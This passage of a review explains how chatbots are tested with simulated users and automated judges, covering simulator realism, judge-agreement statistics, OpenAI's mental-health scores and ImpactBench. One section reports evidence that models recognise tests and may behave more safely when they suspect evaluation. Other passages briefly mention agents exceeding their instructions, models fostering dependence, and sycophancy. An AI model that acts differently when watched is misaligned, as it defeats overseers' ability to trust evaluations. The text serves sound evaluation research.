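where M is the simulator's rate and H the human rate. For short messages this gives 100 × 2 / 30, or about 7 out of 100. Their overall index combines such scores with agreement on task success and on users' ratings of the agent. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, reached 76.0. Different groups of people compared with each other reached 92.7, which is the realistic maximum. Four models that developers had trained specifically to imitate users or human behaviour scored between 46.9 and 67.2. A prompt telling one simulator to behave more like the participants moved some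 features closer to theirs, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Simulated users also differ too little from one another. *The Average Patient* (2026) had 17 models answer symptom questionnaires as patients. The PHQ-9, for example, scores nine symptoms of depression from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). One person can reach a total of 9 with three symptoms scored 3, and another with all nine scored 1. Adding up the differences symptom by symptom puts them 12 points apart. By this measure, real respondents with the same total were on average 1.5 to 11 times further apart than simulated patients, wherever there was enough data to compare them. On most questionnaires, the models reported nearly every symptom at a middling level.

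The same work compares the models with uninjured students from an earlier study who had been told to fake an injury for money. These students answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as injured students with the same total score. Models playing an injured student did so at most 0.37 times as often.

This lack of variety can distort a test. An AI interviewer placed only a quarter of simulated patients in the severity band named in their instructions. It placed about half correctly when each patient's instructions contained a real respondent's symptom profile. An evaluator who used only patients without real profiles would have blamed the interviewer for errors that the simulation partly caused. Real profiles are therefore a practical remedy, though they restored only half to two thirds of the natural variation.

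Simulated patients may also recover too quickly. *PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) compared conversations in which seven models played depressed patients with human conversations about depression. In the human conversations, over 40% of the patients' messages at each of the first 16 turns still dwelt on the problem with little reflection. The simulated patients began to move on at about the third turn. A chatbot tested with such patients could appear to help people who would have improved whatever it said. The human conversations came from crowd workers and actors, because privacy rules restrict access to clinical records, so real patients may change at a different pace. SIM-VAIL's simulated users have the opposite fault, because they are instructed to keep pushing.

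Evaluators with access to conversation logs can look for these faults before a test. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) proposes summarising the task in each real conversation, having the simulator pursue the same task, and comparing the real and simulated conversations on eight features, including emotion, feedback and errors.

### Failures in the same places

In tests by Zhou and colleagues, an agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. It succeeded more often with most simulators than with people. The researchers call simulated users an "easy mode" because these users give complete information early and cooperate when the agent makes mistakes.

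Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that changing only the model that played the user moved an agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. They then had participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria work on 18 of the tasks, grouped into six levels by how often the agent had succeeded in five simulated runs. Their calibration error is

error = Σ wᵢ·|hᵢ − sᵢ|

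where hᵢ and sᵢ are the success rates with people and with simulated users at level i, and wᵢ is that level's share of the human conversations. For American participants the error was 15.1 points. On tasks that had failed in every simulated run, the agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time.

Some of this error may come from how Seshadri and colleagues grouped the tasks. A task can fail five times in a row by bad luck, and a fresh batch of simulated runs would then also look better than the first. This kind of luck cannot explain why the error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English but 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, for whom the agent also succeeded less often.

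The causes of failure differed too. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They traced 62.2% of the failures with people to the user, who might have misunderstood something, for example, compared with 40.0% of the failures with simulated users. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would spend too much effort on the agent's execution and too little on helping confused users.

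### Calibrated User Embeddings

Chang and colleagues' simulator came closer to human results after training on real conversations, but they had to retrain the model that played the user. Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, present a method that works with any language model. Calibrated User Embeddings, or CUE, has four steps:

1. A language model compares what a real user wrote with what four ordinary simulators would have written at the same point, and with other people's conversations. It writes short instructions that capture the differences.
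2. An encoder learns to compress a whole conversation into a list of numbers, the embedding, and a decoder learns to turn the embedding back into instructions.
3. To replay a particular user, the evaluator encodes that person's conversation. To create a new user, the evaluator draws a new embedding from the range the system has learned.
4. The decoded instructions, with example messages from similar training conversations, go into the prompt of the model that plays the user.

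Kantharuban and Mueller did not train the system on whether an agent succeeded or failed. They tested it on 483 of the human conversations Zhou and colleagues collected. The table compares replayed users with an ordinary simulator and a rival method, RealUserSim. The agreement scores run from 0 to 1 and give rare categories the same weight as common ones.

| Model playing the user | Simulator | Error in success rate, points | Agreement on which conversations succeeded | Agreement on the agent's type of failure |
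|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary | 21 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RealUserSim | 43 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CUE | 35 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | Ordinary | 9 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | RealUserSim | 11 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | CUE | 9 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | Ordinary | 21 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | RealUserSim | 32 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
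| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | CUE | 12 | 0.62 | 0.22 |

With the two newer models, CUE improved agreement on the type of failure, although 0.24 is still low. With Llama, the ordinary simulator was still better. The replay test also somewhat favours CUE, because the encoder reads the finished human conversation, including the agent's replies, and the embedding may retain some trace of the outcome despite the training.

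Simulated users that seemed more human did not always produce more accurate results. With GPT 5.4 Mini, a judge model found conversations from a method called PPol the hardest to tell from human ones, yet PPol's success rate differed from the human rate by 22 points. The ordinary simulator, which the judge recognised easily, differed by 9 points. Kantharuban and Mueller therefore recommend checking outcomes directly. They did not test whether CUE preserves the ranking of several agents, which most benchmark users want to know.

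### Users who are neither clear nor correct

In *UserSWE*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied how developers talk to a coding agent, using logs of 20,859 sessions with an assistant deployed inside a company, 13,530 of which involved code changes. They classified each developer message by whether it described the problem clearly or vaguely, and by whether it suggested the correct cause, an off-target one, a wrong one or none.

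According to Wu and colleagues, most benchmarks assume a user who is both clear and correct. Only 19.03% of the 13,530 sessions opened that way. The most common opening, at 52.98%, was a clear description with no suggested cause. Among sessions with at least five turns on the same problem, the user stayed clear and correct throughout in only 2.81%.

The UserSWE simulator draws a sequence of styles from the patterns in the logs, so a user might start with a vague complaint, then blame the wrong component, and only later give useful guidance. Every agent faces the same sequence on a given task, but the information the user reveals next depends on the agent's reply and on the results of software tests. An agent that fixes the bug in k turns out of a maximum of K scores

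(K + 1 − k) / K

and an agent that never fixes it scores 0. Success on the second of five turns is therefore worth 0.8.

On 50 tasks, three of four agents scored higher with a user who was clear and correct throughout than with the realistic sequence. GPT-6-Astra's average fell from 0.656 with the clear user to 0.580 with the realistic one, while Kimi-K3's rose from 0.428 to 0.470. The ranking of the four agents did not change, but the gap between these two shrank by about half. On the full set of 72 tasks, the top agent depended on the number of turns. Claude Fable 5.1 fixed the most bugs in a single turn (31.9%), and GPT-6-Astra fixed the most within eight (81.9%).

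Calibrating a simulator on logs makes its style more realistic, but only a comparison with people can show whether the target model fails at the same points with real users as with simulated ones. Zhou and colleagues suggest that evaluators use simulators to compare many models, have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, and report whether the ranking holds.

The same caution applies to how simulated users react to a model. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026) reports that simulated users responded little to a sycophantic assistant, but warns against taking this as evidence that such an assistant is safe for people.

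### What agreement between a judge and experts means

Evaluators usually validate an automated judge by comparing its scores with experts' scores. Three common measures of agreement can give different impressions of the same judge.

A *correlation* measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 1 when they do so perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose an expert scores five conversations 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the judge scores them 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The correlation is 1, even though the judge's scores are always two points too high.

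An *intraclass correlation* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the conversations, rather than from differences between raters or from chance. The version that requires raters to give the same scores, not just rank the conversations in the same order, is about 0.56 in this example.

*Cohen's kappa* applies to categories, such as "harmful" and "acceptable". Like the κ in PARADISE, it corrects for chance agreement:

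κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Suppose the judge and an expert each flag 10 of 100 conversations, and both flag 5 of the same conversations. They agree on 90 conversations, but they would be expected to agree on 82 by chance. Kappa is therefore 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44.

A judge that is consistently two points too severe can still rank models correctly, so a high correlation is enough for ranking. If a developer blocks the release of every model that scores above 3, the scores themselves must also be accurate.

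Automated judges can err in different directions on different questions. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate customer service conversations that participants had also rated. It rated the agent 1.11 points more human-like than they did, a large gap on a short scale, but was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task. Participants also disagreed with τ-bench's automatic check, which applies a fixed rule. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful. Some participants may have been wrong, since a customer cannot see whether the agent changed the database correctly.

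Automated judges may be more reliable when given narrower questions. Hoang and colleagues cite earlier work in which judge models' scores for simulated patients contradicted experts' scores. In their own benchmark, the judge model only sorts messages into defined categories, such as positive, negative or neutral, and ordinary formulas compute the results from those labels. The benchmark's ranking of simulators agreed with the preferences of 20 mental health professionals, with a kappa of 0.82.

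### Why disagreement among experts limits the result

No judge can agree perfectly with experts who disagree with each other. If two equally reliable experts correlate at r, and their errors are independent, then even a judge that always gave the true score would correlate with one expert at only

√r

In SIM-VAIL, two doctors agreed at 0.41. If that figure is treated as a correlation, the judge could score at most about 0.64. Its score of 0.49 is therefore better than it looks, at about three quarters of the maximum.

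Averaging several experts raises the ceiling, because their errors partly cancel out. With five doctors who agree at 0.41, the ceiling would be about 0.88. But averaging does not remove a misconception that all the experts share, so the choice of experts matters as much as their number. If most general practitioners would reassure someone with OCD as readily as the chatbot does, a judge that agrees with them will miss the same harm.

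### What a flag means when failures are rare

Even when a judge is accurate, most of the conversations it flags can be false alarms. A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of real failures it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of sound conversations it does not flag. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and 2% of 10,000 conversations contain a real failure.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
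|---|---|---|---|
| Real failure | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Sound conversation | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 flagged conversations, or about 27%, are real failures. An evaluator who reported the share of conversations flagged would put the failure rate at 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. If 30% of conversations failed, as might happen in a test designed to provoke failures, about 89% of the same judge's flags would be correct. A judge that works well on simulated crises can therefore give misleading results on ordinary conversations.

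The false alarms also make differences between models look smaller. If a second model fails in 4% of conversations, twice as often as the first, the judge flags 8.4% of its conversations, only a quarter more than the first model's 6.7%.

If people label a sample of the conversations, the evaluator can estimate both kinds of error and correct the result:

true rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

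In the example, this gives (0.067 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 2%. The correction works only if the estimates of sensitivity and specificity are precise. If the judge's real specificity were 94% and the evaluator still assumed 95%, the corrected rate would be 3.2%. People also have to label conversations the judge did not flag, since these contain the failures it missed. In the example, only about one in 470 of them is a failure, so a sample of 500 would probably contain just one or two. Estimating sensitivity precisely therefore requires a lot of human labelling or a separate set of known failures.

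### Errors that simulator, target and judge share

The evaluator can also send the flagged conversations to a second judge. If the second judge is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, it confirms 162 of the 180 real failures and about 25 of the 490 false alarms, so about 87% of the remaining flags are correct. If it makes exactly the same errors as the first, it confirms all 670 and the evaluator learns nothing. Real judges share some of their errors, so the benefit of adding a second one falls between these two cases.

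Errors are more likely to coincide when the simulated user, target model and judge come from the same developer or learned from similar data. The simulated user might always express despair in phrases that the target model recognises easily. The target might answer with a fluent but unhelpful message, and the judge might approve because it would have written something similar. All three models would miss a failure that a person would notice, and repeating the test would make the wrong result look more reliable.

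Using a judge from another developer reduces this risk. In UserSWE, one model writes each verdict and the user's next message, and a model from a different developer can rewrite them before they take effect. The reviewers rewrote 40.9% of the decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol changed 62.4% of those it reviewed, and Claude Opus 5 changed 25.4%. The difference could mean that Opus 5 made more mistakes as a judge or that GPT-5.6 Sol was a stricter reviewer, and only human labels could show which.

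Evaluators can also vary the simulator. *FIGS* reran 100 sycophancy scenarios with three simulators of increasing strength. Each target model's sycophancy rate varied by at most seven points, but failures on the benchmark's other measure rose steeply as the simulator became stronger. A single GLM model judged all the conversations, including those of a GLM target, so varying the simulator could not reveal errors shared by the judge and that target.

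### Models that recognise a test

The result can also change if the target model recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Frontier models can distinguish test transcripts from transcripts of real use with accuracy well above chance. The reasoning that some models write before answering includes statements that they are being tested.

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they remark that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, 2026) reports that such remarks had little effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. Aranguri and Bloom found that models tended to behave more safely when they made such remarks, and that in Kimi K2.5 the remarks caused additional refusals on a safety benchmark. Counting remarks is not enough to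 detect whether awareness of testing affects behaviour, because models trained on documents about how evaluations work scored as safer without making any. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) also cautions that a model may still recognise a test after researchers have suppressed the remark.

These findings mostly concern refusals and general safety tests, so they do not show how a model treats a distressed user it suspects is simulated. Suspicion could make the model more cautious, which could raise or lower its wellbeing score. The model might suggest professional help sooner and so look safer than it is in ordinary use. It might also give a bare refusal, which Archiwaranguprok and colleagues' judge could count as harmful.

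Developers and evaluators already take the problem seriously. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that observing no failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should consider such a result alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

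The simulated user may not be the most obvious clue that a conversation is a test. In the audits described in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), no model remarked unprompted that an AI was playing the user, although a model could notice this without mentioning it. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) tries to make tests more realistic by continuing from real sessions, so that the target model starts with a genuine history. A judge then compares each continuation with real transcripts to check whether the simulated part makes it less realistic. These audits concern agents that exceed their instructions. To audit effects on wellbeing this way, evaluators would need users' permission to continue from their private conversations about distress.

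## Conversation tests used to compare and release models

AI companies run conversation tests before they release a model and publish some of the scores in a system card, a document that describes the model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's system cards show its move from fixed-history tests to live conversations with simulated users. They also show how much a result can depend on the method, because OpenAI often measures the same model in several ways.

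### Old conversations with a new last reply

In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, a version of GPT-5, to respond better to users in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the updated model with the August version, partly on two new tests, one for emotional reliance and one for mental health. The mental health test covers users who show signs of isolated delusions, psychosis or mania. An automated judge checks each reply against OpenAI's policies, and the score is the share of replies without disallowed content.

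| Test | August 2025 version | October 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Self-harm, user expresses intent | 0.874 | 0.933 |
| Self-harm, user seeks instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 |

The new tests contain more than 1,000 conversations each, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes such conversations as typically very long, with bad replies from past models already in the history. For example, the model being tested might have to write the next reply after thirty turns in which an older model agreed that aircraft were following the user.

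This design tests whether a model can recover from a bad start, which Luthra's experiments showed is difficult. It does not test whether the model would have made the same mistakes itself. A model that would have questioned the aircraft story in the second turn gets no credit for that, because the test starts after those mistakes have been made.

Conversations that suggest psychosis or suicidal thinking are a tiny share of ChatGPT's traffic, so a random sample would contain too few of them to distinguish one model from another. OpenAI therefore built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so it warns against reading the August model's score of 0.273 as a 73% failure rate among distressed users.

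Choosing cases this way can also exaggerate an improvement. Suppose two models each fail in 10% of conversations, and their failures are unrelated. If an evaluator keeps only the conversations in which the first model failed, the first model scores 0 and the second about 0.9, although they are equally safe. OpenAI says only that "existing models" had trouble with the cases, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 0.273 to 0.926 comes from this selection.

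The rise in test scores can be compared with OpenAI's estimate of the change in undesired replies in real traffic, and with psychiatrists' and psychologists' ratings of more than 1,800 replies to difficult messages. The first column of figures below is calculated from the test scores. For mental health, for example, the failure rate fell from 72.7% to 7.4%, a reduction of 90%.

| Reduction in undesired replies | Automated test, compared with August GPT-5 | Real traffic, compared with August GPT-5 | Clinicians' ratings, compared with GPT-4o |
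|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 90% | 65% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 95% | 80% | 42% |

All three methods showed an improvement, but the automated tests showed by far the largest one in the two areas where those tests were new. The clinicians compared the update with an older model, GPT-4o, so their figures may be lower partly because GPT-4o left less room for improvement.

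### How far the clinicians disagreed

Clinicians who judged whether the same reply was desirable or undesirable agreed in 71% to 77% of cases, which OpenAI calls fair agreement. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, also depends on how many replies the clinicians judged undesirable. If they judged half undesirable, they would agree on 50% by chance, and kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If they judged only a fifth undesirable, they would agree on 68% by chance, and kappa would be between 0.09 and 0.28.

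A model can therefore comply with OpenAI's policy in 98% of its replies without 98% of clinicians approving of them. The policy sets one answer to questions clinicians disagree on, such as how firmly to contradict a delusion, and the automated judge applies that answer. This makes the scores more consistent than those from a panel of clinicians would be, but a higher score shows closer compliance with one company's view of good care.

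### When the same model gets a different score

In November 2025, OpenAI again published scores for the same two versions of GPT-5, alongside its new GPT-5.1 models. The August version scored 0.688 on emotional reliance, up from 0.507 two weeks earlier, and 0.251 on mental health, down from 0.273. OpenAI had warned that the new tests might change. Since the same model's scores can shift this much, it is safer to compare scores only within one system card.

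In the November card, GPT-5.1 Instant scored worse than the October model on mental health (0.883 versus 0.944) and emotional reliance (0.945 versus 0.986). OpenAI also ran A/B tests, in which some users receive the new model and others the old one. In these tests, GPT-5.1 Instant appeared slightly better on mental health and slightly worse on emotional reliance. OpenAI had little statistical confidence in either result, because the tests were small and undesired replies are extremely rare.

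The conflicting results on mental health could both be correct, because the tests use different conversations. The fixed histories are close to a worst case, while the A/B test reflects whatever users wrote that week. A model could become worse at recovering a conversation that has already gone wrong but better at keeping ordinary ones from going wrong.

### Live conversations with an adversarial user

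By May 2026, OpenAI was also reporting results from live simulations, in a section of its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) called "Dynamic Mental Health Benchmarks with Adversarial User Simulations". As in SIM-VAIL, a simulated user adapts to the target model's replies and tries to make it fail. The conversations are long and involve mental health, emotional reliance or self-harm. OpenAI does not say there which model plays the user, how many conversations it ran or how long they were.

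OpenAI also changed its definition of failure. It scores only the last reply in the fixed-history tests, but in the live tests it checks every reply and scores the share that comply with policy. The table combines the May results with those in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card from August.

| Card | Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.818 | 0.976 | 0.842 |
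| May 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.976 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.924 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.999 | 0.963 | 0.913 |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.984 | 0.987 | 0.816 |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.996 | 0.965 | 0.839 |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 0.991 | 0.989 | 0.967 |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.981 | 0.961 | 0.901 |
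| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.977 | 0.965 | 0.911 |

On self-harm, GPT-5.3 Instant failed in 7.6% of its messages according to the May card and in 18.4% according to the August card. OpenAI says that it scores the latest version of each older model and that its policies, judges and test cases change over time, any of which could explain the difference. On mental health, two models had perfect scores in May, so that test cannot show whether a third model is better than them.

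The most informative result is the decline on self-harm in August, when GPT-5.6 Sol replaced the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant for paying users. The new model scored 0.901 on the live test, compared with 0.967 for the older model. The failure rate tripled from 3.3% to 9.9% of messages, a statistically significant increase. On OpenAI's standard self-harm test, which scores only the last reply, the two models were practically equal, at 0.934 and 0.937. A developer using only the standard test would have missed the decline, which is the kind that live tests are supposed to find. However, the two tests use different cases, so the live format may not be the only reason their results differ.

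OpenAI's online experiments, however, showed no increase in undesired replies about self-harm, and the company released the model while promising to investigate the discrepancy. The simulated users may have exposed a weakness that real users rarely encounter. The online experiments could also easily have missed a real increase, because, as OpenAI said in November, such replies are so rare that small experiments measure them imprecisely.

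A per-message score also doesn't show how many conversations contain a failure. If each conversation had ten model replies and failures were independent, 65% of GPT-5.6 Sol's self-harm conversations would contain at least one failure, compared with 29% for its predecessor. If the failures were instead concentrated in as few conversations as possible, the figures would be 10% and 3%. OpenAI could make the results easier to interpret by also publishing the share of conversations with a failure.

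These scores are for the models without the ChatGPT app's additional safeguards. They are also for an earlier generation of models, since OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists cards for GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra.

### Tests for users under 18

In the August card, OpenAI also published separate results for teenagers for the first time. Its policies are stricter for users it believes are under 18, and the judge applies those stricter policies. The examples come from difficult real conversations, and the teenage results are grouped with the standard self-harm test, not with the live simulations.

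| Category, users under 18 | GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges | 0.725 | 0.865 | 0.857 |
| Eating disorders | 0.635 | 0.808 | 0.810 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.937 | 0.921 | 0.927 |
| Self-harm | 0.977 | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| Sexual content | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.984 |
| Gore | 0.832 | 0.872 | 0.867 |

Emotional reliance was the only category in which both new models scored lower than the June update. The decline was small, and OpenAI reports no statistically significant differences. But that statement also appears to cover eating disorders, where the score rose by 17 points. A rise that large would be significant in an ordinary comparison of two percentages with only about 50 cases per model. Either the test set is very small or OpenAI did not mean every category. In both cases, a change of one or two points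 is weak evidence of a real difference.

A month later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories, most of all on eating disorders and age-restricted goods. OpenAI had built the protections for teenagers into more of the model's training. The Astra card also includes tests on self-harm and violence in which the user's intent can be clear from the whole conversation but not from any single message. OpenAI ran these tests with and without a safeguard that combines warning signs from several of a user's conversations. A test in which the model sees only one conversation cannot measure the benefit of such a safeguard or any new errors it introduces.

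### Scoring against written criteria

Fixed histories remain common in health research, but the scoring differs. HLTH's *OpenAI Launches HealthBench to Evaluate Healthcare AI Safety* (2025) describes another OpenAI test, HealthBench, in which the model must write the best possible reply to the last message in each of 5,000 simulated conversations. OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians. The judge awards points for each physician-written criterion the reply meets, such as mentioning a particular fact. This method rewards useful content, unlike the policy tests, which only penalise disallowed content.

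Longer replies have more chances to meet a criterion, so OpenAI corrects scores for length. It subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter replies. GPT-5.6 Sol's replies averaged 1,514 characters, which raised its score from 52.1 to 55.0. GPT-5.5 Instant's replies averaged 1,922 characters, which raised its score from 50.9 to 51.4. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore leads by 1.2 points before the correction and 3.6 after it, so two thirds of the reported improvement comes from writing shorter replies. Shorter replies may well help readers, but nobody asked readers whether they did.

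*HealthBench-Psych* (2026) selects the mental health conversations from HealthBench. It warns that scores on fixed conversations measure how well a model meets the benchmark's criteria and are not evidence that the model is safe or effective for mental health support.

In September 2026, OpenAI released MentalHealthBench, a larger test of this type for mental health. More than 80 licensed experts helped develop it, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). Most earlier tests focused on emergencies. MentalHealthBench also covers everyday stress, difficult relationships and people supporting someone else, which is closer to what most users discuss with a chatbot.

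The conversations in MentalHealthBench are probably fixed. DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), a machine-written Chinese news item, reports 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages and 5,262 weighted criteria, or about four per conversation. Experts can write criteria for a particular reply only if they know what comes before it. In a live simulation, each target model produces a different conversation, so the criteria have to be general enough to fit them all. If the conversations are fixed, MentalHealthBench has the usual limit of a fixed-history test, and OpenAI has added live tests while keeping the older format.

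### How ImpactBench turns a concern into a conversation

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) presents a live, public alternative to developers' own tests. The benchmark covers far more than mental health and includes models from several companies. Its 809 metrics, each describing one behaviour, come from 26 existing or newly submitted benchmarks. A model passes the 460 positive metrics by showing the desirable behaviour described and the 349 negative metrics by avoiding the harmful one.

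One positive metric concerns whether a model invites users to think a decision through for themselves. It becomes a conversation as follows:

1. A language model drafts the metric from the source material, and members of the research team check that it is faithful, clear and observable.
2. GPT-5.6 Sol writes three scenarios for the metric. In one, a learner has to choose between a design course and a programming course and asks the chatbot to decide.
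3. Each scenario gets a teenage and an adult version. The learner might be at secondary school in one and in adult education in the other.
4. The scenario sets "anchors", which are aims for the simulated user at particular turns. At turn three, the learner might mention that the enrolment deadline is close.
5. Claude Sonnet 5 plays the learner for up to six turns. It words each message to fit the target model's last reply, and keeps pressing for a direct recommendation.
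6. GPT-5.6 Luna reads the conversation and decides whether the behaviour occurred. If the model has only compared the two courses, without inviting the learner to weigh them, the answer is no.

The software then converts the verdict into a pass or a fail. The judge is not told whether the behaviour is supposed to be good or bad, which prevents it from just rewarding a pleasant conversation. Testing the 809 metrics with three scenarios, two ages and ten target models produces 48,540 conversations.

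The anchors are a compromise between a script and a free conversation. When the same scenario was repeated, the simulated users differed on 18.9% of the planned aims without anchors and on 6.1% with them. When the simulated user was instructed to provoke a failure, the share of conversations with a failure rose from 35.9% to 39.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

### What the ImpactBench percentages mean

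The models showed desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the conversations that tested for it, and avoided harmful behaviour in 53.1% of the others. Results for a few areas differ widely from these averages.

| Area | Desirable behaviour shown | Harmful behaviour avoided |
|---|---|---|
| All metrics | 68.7% | 53.1% |
| Mental and emotional health | 79.1% | 53.1% |
| Agency and purpose | 56.0% | 43.9% |
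| Learning and skill development | 45.9% | 16.3% |
| Physical health | 72.9% | 34.9% |
| Privacy and security | 80.6% | 72.8% |

The low scores for learning came from models that did the user's work. In one conversation, a model carried out and interpreted the data analysis for a simulated university student's psychology paper. The models supported independent reasoning less often with teenagers than with adults, and more often behaved in ways that encourage dependence. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues report that the companies' models differed by up to 38.6 points in avoiding harm, but only by up to 15.9 points in being helpful. Rankings changed with the age group and the weight given to each of the 26 benchmarks, so a single overall ranking would be misleading.

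Archiwaranguprok and colleagues conclude that models promote good outcomes more reliably than they avoid bad ones. Part of this difference could come from the scoring. In a simple case, a model passes a positive metric if it shows a good behaviour in any of six replies, but passes a negative metric only if it avoids a bad behaviour in all six. If each behaviour has an independent 12% chance of appearing in each reply, it will appear in about 54% of conversations, so the model passes about 54% of positive metrics and 46% of negative ones. With twelve replies, the same model would pass about 78% and 22%. The judge has extra rules for conflicting evidence, which may reduce this effect for some metrics. Even so, the two percentages are not on the same scale, and both depend on the length of the conversation.

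The simulated users tried to make the models fail and changed tactics when a model resisted, so 53.1% is not an estimate of how often people come away unharmed. Members of the research team rated the pressure as significant or extreme in 70.9% of a sample of conversations.

External experts also checked a sample of the judge's verdicts, and agreement was respectable. The majority of experts agreed with the judge in 83.3% of cases. The kappa was 0.667, which implies chance agreement of 50%, as would be expected if the judge had found the behaviour in half of the sample. When the judge scored the same 240 conversations three times, its verdict stayed the same in 82.5% of them. Averages over thousands of conversations can still be reliable with this much error if the errors do not favour particular models. They might here, because GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 served as judge and simulated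 user and were also among the ten models tested. In SIM-VAIL, models judged their own replies more leniently than other models did.

### What six turns leave out

A six-turn limit suits tests of behaviour that a user can trigger quickly, such as writing an essay on request, better than tests of emotional reliance. A person who gradually stops calling friends does so over weeks and many sessions, often with a memory feature that gives the model details they confided earlier. A six-turn scenario therefore has to present someone who is already attached, so it tests how the model responds to that person but not how it behaved while the attachment was forming.

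A test with this limit also misses late changes. If it stopped at the sixth turn, it could record some of Luthra's conversations as recoveries, even though the models later endorsed the delusion again.

ImpactBench ran one conversation for each combination of scenario and model, while SIM-VAIL ran three. Running only one is a sensible way to cover many subjects, but it makes the result for any single scenario unreliable. A parent who wants to know how a model responds to a teenager with an eating disorder would do better to use the public website to look at the group of related metrics and read some of the transcripts.

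The benchmark does not measure any person's wellbeing, despite its name. Its metrics are based on research that links certain behaviours to good or bad outcomes, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues write that evaluators will ultimately have to relate such behaviours to validated human outcomes.

### When the developer trains on similar cases

OpenAI's guides to sensitive conversations describe good and bad replies, and the company uses them both to teach its models and to measure the results. The live simulations have a similar double role, since OpenAI credits them with "continued improvements in safety performance". A company that finds a dangerous weakness should correct it, but the score then measures performance on problems the company has already worked on, and may overstate performance on others.

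Repeated testing can inflate a score even if none of the test conversations enter the training data. Suppose a developer tests ten candidate versions of a model on the same 500 cases, and each version's true compliance rate is 95%. Chance alone will give the best of them a score of about 96.5%. If the developer releases that version and publishes its score, the failure rate will appear to be about 3.5% when it is really 5%. Retesting the chosen version on a fresh set of cases would remove this bias.

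OpenAI takes this kind of precaution when testing for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. For GPT-6 Astra, half of the prompts in the fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacking model that had produced none of the training data, and the live tests used attackers quite different from those in training. A developer could do the same in a wellbeing test by using simulated users whose personas, problems and writing styles it had kept out of training. If the model did equally well with familiar and unfamiliar users, the improvement would be more likely to carry over to the public.

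Anyone can inspect the scenarios in an open benchmark such as ImpactBench, including developers who want a better score. Outsiders cannot examine the conversations behind OpenAI's live tests, but keeping those conversations private also keeps them out of other companies' training data. An independent evaluator with unpublished test cases avoids both problems, at least until developers learn what the cases are like.

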